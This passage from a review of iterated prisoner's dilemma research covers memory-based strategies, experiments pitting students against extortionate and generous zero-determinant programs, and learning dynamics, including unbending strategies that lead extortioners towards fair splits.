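Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, also found that longer memory favours cooperation, in a model where players interact only with their neighbours in a network. They worked out how large b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half of the time when selection is weak and new strategies are rare. For a one-shot game the threshold is a number τ that depends on the network. For endless games without errors, in which players use strategies that never randomize, the thresholds are

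(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) for reactive strategies and

(529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) for memory-one strategies.

If τ is 10, the threshold falls from 10 in a one-shot game to 3.4 with reactive strategies and about 1.9 with memory-one strategies. In some networks τ is negative, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation in a one-shot game. If τ is −100, repeating the game brings the threshold to about 5.3 for reactive strategies and 2.3 for memory-one strategies. Remembering more rounds lowers the thresholds further.

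This does not contradict Press and Dyson's theorem, which concerns an opponent's payoffs against one fixed memory-one player. In an evolving population, players with longer memories also meet each other.

The advantage of extra information depends on accurate play and long games. For reactive strategies that never randomize, any error rate above zero raises the threshold back to its one-shot value. Memory-one strategies, which also use the player's own last move, do better than reactive ones when errors are rare and the game is likely to continue, but worse when errors are common or games are short. A memory of two or three rounds likewise helps only if the game usually lasts long enough for players to use it.

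## What happens against people and against opponents that learn?

When player X confines payoffs to a line or region, the opponent Y still determines where in it they fall. Theorists usually assume that Y will find the point where Y earns the most. In experiments, many people settle for less because they dislike an unfair split, and learning programs sometimes stop before they reach that point.

### Students against extortionate and generous programs

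In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program that used one of four zero-determinant (ZD) strategies. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which are the standard payoffs in units of ten cents. The students knew neither the number of rounds nor that they faced a program.

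| Program | X's strategy | Slope | X's average if Y always cooperates | X's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0; 0) | 1/3 | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0; 0) | 2/3 | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | (1, 0.077, 1, 0.154; 1) | 2/3 | 3 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364; 1) | 1/3 | 3 | 2.37 |

Against all four strategies, a student earns the most by cooperating in every round, and the incentives to cooperate are similar. Switching from full defection to full cooperation raises the student's average payoff by 0.91 against strong extortion and by 0.77 against strong generosity.

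The programs controlled the payoffs as the theory predicts. Every extortionate program earned more than its human opponent. The students averaged about 1.28 against strong extortion and 2.80 against strong generosity, calculated from their total earnings minus the €10 they received for taking part. The lines that the programs enforce predict 1.31 and 2.79.

But the extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones, because students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, fewer than 14% of the students facing extortion cooperated every time, and a third never cooperated. Among those facing generous programs, more than 63% cooperated every time, and one in 30 never did.

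A student who refuses to cooperate with an extortioner loses some payoff, but the extortioner loses more. Cooperating in ten percentage points fewer rounds lowered a student's payoff by 0.11 per round and the strongly extortionate program's by 0.29. The ratio of these losses is about 2.6, close to the ratio of three that the slope of 1/3 implies.

Hilbe and colleagues considered two explanations for the students' behaviour. The students may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, or they may have cared about fairness. The researchers favoured fairness because the generous programs were just as hard to work out. In a questionnaire, more than half of the participants said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

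Simple reciprocity would also produce much of the gap. Across the experiment, students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% after it had defected. A student who followed these two rates as a fixed rule would, in the long run, cooperate about 37% of the time against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones, close to the actual 34% and 68%. A student could therefore punish extortion without noticing it, just by responding to an opponent who often defects. However, the two rates come from the same data as the results they are compared with, and a fixed rule cannot explain why cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten.

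### When extortion wins

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether they told the students that the opponent was a computer program. Each of the eight combinations of program, game length and information had 32 students. The table shows which program earned more.

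| | Students knew it was a computer | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **500 rounds** | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26) | Generous |
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference | Generous |

The 2014 result held up under the original conditions, and a longer game alone did not reverse it. Among students who played 500 rounds without knowing that they faced a computer, cooperation with the extortionate program fell over time. Extortion won only when students knew they faced a computer and also had time to learn. In that condition, they cooperated in 68% of rounds with the extortionate program and in 65% with the generous one. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and the program averaged 3.13 per round over the last 60, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

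The two experiments gave consistent results on payoff control and under the conditions they share. They differ in how often people cooperated with an extortioner, which payoff control does not determine. Even in the long game with informed students, extortion benefited only the program. The lines imply that students averaged about 1.65 against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one.

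Knowing that the opponent is a computer might matter for at least two reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Punishing a program that will never change is also pointless, whereas a human opponent might give in. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no student faced a person who was known to be using a fixed strategy.

### Do people extort each other?

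A program can follow exact probabilities for hundreds of rounds, but it is less clear whether people would choose to extort. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, one student could earn a €10 bonus by making at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either student could earn it, and the rest had no bonus.

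| | No bonus | Bonus for one named player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Average payoff per round | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |
| Players classed as generous | 9 | | |
| Players classed as extortionate | | 8 | 11 |

Before the bonus was added, extortionate players earned less than the generous players in pairs that had no bonus, but with it they earned more. Their partners often defected to punish them, but the extortionate players did not become more cooperative as the game went on. Afterwards, the students rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average rating of 2.0, and extortionate players with a bonus reserved for them received 5.1.

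Becks and Milinski identified these strategies from how the two players' payoffs rose with cooperation, not from estimates of the players' response probabilities. This shows that the payoffs resembled those of ZD strategies, but not that the students used them. Becks and Milinski acknowledge that they could not formally prove strict extortion when both players could win the bonus.

Unequal power has a similar effect to the bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had a stronger position than their co-players, including the option to replace one of them. Of 29 players in this position, 13 behaved extortionately. They cooperated in 37% of rounds and earned 27.1 cents per round, while their co-players cooperated in 59% and earned 16.1 cents. The players in the stronger position who did not extort earned 22.1 cents. People may also prefer to have extortioners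 act for them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports that groups elected representatives who contributed less than others to a shared goal while pushing the others to make up the difference.

An extortioner also needs the opponent to understand the deal. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) tested this with a trust game in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, one player, the truster, does best by cooperating if the other player, the trustee, cooperates at least a quarter of the time. A trustee could therefore cooperate in half of the rounds and still make cooperation worthwhile for the truster.

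However, this arrangement fails if trusters see only the trustee's last move. A truster who accepts some defections cannot tell a trustee who cooperates half the time from one who has stopped cooperating, so the trustee is tempted to always defect. If trusters can see how often the trustee has cooperated, they can refuse to deal with anyone who falls below the expected rate.

The results matched this reasoning. When trusters saw the trustee's record, 10 of 29 trustees earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. In a version where trustees chose a probability and a computer made the moves, 17 of 29 did. When trusters saw only the last move, none of the 27 trustees did in either version. In the prisoner's dilemma, Y likewise has to infer X's probabilities from a long series of moves, which helps explain why extortion took hundreds of rounds to work.

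### Learners who climb towards a higher payoff

Now suppose that Y cares only about its own payoff but finds a good strategy by trial and error. Press and Dyson conjectured, from simulations, that such a learner could always reach full cooperation with an extortioner. Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger later proved a stronger result for games in which 2P < S + T < 2R, which include the standard game. They showed that if X enforces any line with a positive slope, every path along which Y's payoff keeps rising leads to the highest payoff Y can get.

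Mirani and McAvoy simulated what happens outside these conditions. Y starts with a random memory-one strategy and repeatedly changes its four probabilities by a small step in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. If a step takes a probability below 0 or above 1, Y sets it back to 0 or 1.

They proved that Y never stops at a strategy whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, unless X is using an equalizer or Repeat. Against a randomly chosen X, Y ends up with a strategy that never randomizes, such as always cooperating or always defecting. Y's final payoff therefore equals that of one of the eleven opponents that determine X's enforced region, but it may not be the highest of the eleven payoffs.

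Even ZD strategies do not always lead Y to the best payoff in games that don't meet Chen and Zinger's conditions. For each of three such games, Mirani and McAvoy tested 100 ZD strategies with baseline P, each against 100 random starting strategies for Y.

| T, R, P, S | Condition it breaks | ZD strategies with more than one endpoint | Starts that ended below the best payoff, for those strategies |
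|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 0, −1 | S + T < 2R | 71 of 100 | About 8% |
| 9, 3, 0, −1 | S + T < 2R | 78 of 100 | About 15% |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | S + T > 2P | 100 of 100 | About 15% |

In the last game, some learners ended in mutual defection against every one of the 100 strategies.

When X's strategy is not ZD, a learner can get stuck even with the standard payoffs. This happened with only a minority of the 1,000 strategies that Mirani and McAvoy sampled, but the loss could be large. One of their examples is (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015). If Y always cooperates with this X, Y averages 2.57 and X averages 3.29. If Y always defects, Y averages 1.06 and X averages 0.99. Yet about 61% of the learners ended up always defecting.

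This happens because X rewards cooperation only if Y keeps it up. X rarely starts to cooperate, whatever Y does. Once both players cooperate, X continues for more than 300 rounds on average, but stops almost immediately if Y defects. If Y normally defects and occasionally tries cooperating, it loses about a point each time and gets almost nothing back. To do better, Y would have to switch to cooperating after several different outcomes in a single change of strategy, so a Y that learns in small steps never finds the improvement.

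Where Y starts can greatly affect X's payoff while barely changing Y's. In another example, Y can stop at any of three endpoints, which give Y 1.81, 1.85 or 1.87 and X 0.80, 3.77 or 2.83, respectively. Y most often stopped at the first, which gave both players the least.

Some randomness in the search helps, but not reliably. Mirani and McAvoy tried a learner that samples nearby strategies at random and switches when one gives a higher payoff. Widening the range it sampled from raised its average payoff in about 49% of cases and lowered it in 16%. They found it more promising to let Y make occasional errors in its moves while it learns.

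The safest design for X is therefore a positive-slope ZD strategy in a game that meets Chen and Zinger's conditions. If the opponent can work out the whole game, X only needs to confine payoffs to a region where the opponent's best point is the one X wants. If the opponent is a learner, there must also be a path to that point along which the learner's payoff keeps rising.

### When both players learn

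When both players learn selfishly, the payoffs available to each change as the other learns. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated such pairs in the donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1. Both players began with random memory-one strategies and switched to a slightly different one whenever it raised their own payoff. About 6% of 100,000 pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

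The researchers compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A player who uses this rule aims to raise the sum of the payoffs and to reduce the difference between them. At each step the player picks one of these aims at random, and is more likely to pick reducing the difference when the difference is larger. The player then accepts a new strategy only if it serves the chosen aim.

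When one player used this rule and the other remained selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating. Suppose both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded player tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate now and then. If the selfish player takes advantage, the payoff gap widens, and the fairness-minded player turns to strategies that reduce it. It gradually learns to cooperate conditionally, until cooperation is the selfish player's best reply. The fairness-minded player can reach such a strategy without knowing the partner conditions.

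Both aims are necessary. In simulations, players who cared only about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs, and those who cared only about the total cooperated unconditionally while the selfish player defected. Against either type of opponent, a selfish learner does better with fewer than about 20 learning steps, and the fairness-minded learner does better after about 60.

McAvoy and colleagues then used the two rules to reinterpret the experiment from 2014. Students cooperated with the two strong programs in about 31% of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one. A simulated selfish learner came to cooperate fully with both programs, whereas the fairness-minded learner held back against the extortionate one.

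This is good evidence against purely selfish learning, but it does not favor their rule over plain reciprocity, which also predicts less cooperation with an extortioner. They add that the difference between the programs disappears when people know they face a computer. In Wang and colleagues' data, this is true only for the 500-round games. In the 60-round games, informed students still cooperated more with the generous program.

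### Making an extortioner give way

The students who refused to cooperate in 2014 could not change their opponent's behavior, because it was a fixed program. Refusing can work if the extortioner learns. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that lead an extortioner to offer an equal split out of self-interest.

Let X be the player with the fixed strategy and Y the extortioner, whose gain above P is k times X's gain. X's strategy is "unbending" if it meets two conditions:

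- Y's payoff falls whenever Y raises the ratio k.
- Y's payoff does not depend on how quickly Y switches moves, so Y cannot make up for the loss by changing its speed.

A payoff-maximizing Y then lowers k towards 1, where its strategy becomes a form of tit-for-tat and both players earn the same.

We can calculate Y's average payoff against four different strategies, using the standard payoffs and no discounting.

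| Y's ratio k | X always cooperates | X plays win-stay lose-shift | X plays (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | X plays (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.08 | 2.04 | 2.83 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 1.84 |

If X always cooperates or plays win-stay lose-shift, Y earns more by being greedier. The other two strategies are unbending. Chen and Fu show that every ZD strategy with a baseline above P and a slope between 0 and 1 is unbending, and this includes the generous ZD strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). The PSO Gambler came from a computer search for high-scoring strategies. It belongs to a non-ZD class in which X always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after exploiting Y. Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only in games where T + S < 2P.

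The table also adds to Akin's advice to answer extortion with a generous partner strategy. Akin compared holding out with giving in completely. Against a player who holds out, Y gains from every small reduction in k, so a learner who takes only small steps will still reach a fair split.

Chen and Fu's second paper from 2023, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, extends the argument to an opponent who may use any reactive strategy, not only an extortionate one. It gives proofs for the donation game. If X uses an unbending ZD strategy, Y always learns to cooperate. If X's strategy is of the same type as the PSO Gambler, the result can depend on Y's initial strategy.

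For example, let the benefit be 4 and the cost 1, and let X play (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125). Suppose that Y never cooperates after X defects and cooperates with probability a after X cooperates. If a starts above 1/7, Y learns to raise it to 1, and both players end up with the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. If a starts below 1/7, Y learns to defect always and averages about 2.22. X is too forgiving here because it cooperates with probability 0.3125 after mutual defection. If X lowers that probability to 1/4 or less, Y learns to cooperate from any starting value of a.

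In practice, X may also be tempted to change, because an unbending player loses by holding out against an extortioner, just as the students did. Chen and Fu therefore simulated pairs in which both players adapt, at different speeds. They found that X could still bring about fairness and cooperation if it remained partly unbending. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports a similar benefit when players interact only with their neighbours.

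Being unbending works only on an extortioner who wants a high payoff. The players in Becks and Milinski's experiment who could win a bonus aimed instead to finish at least 10% ahead of their partners. Lowering k towards 1 would have raised their earnings from the game but lost them the bonus, so they had good reason to put up with the punishment.
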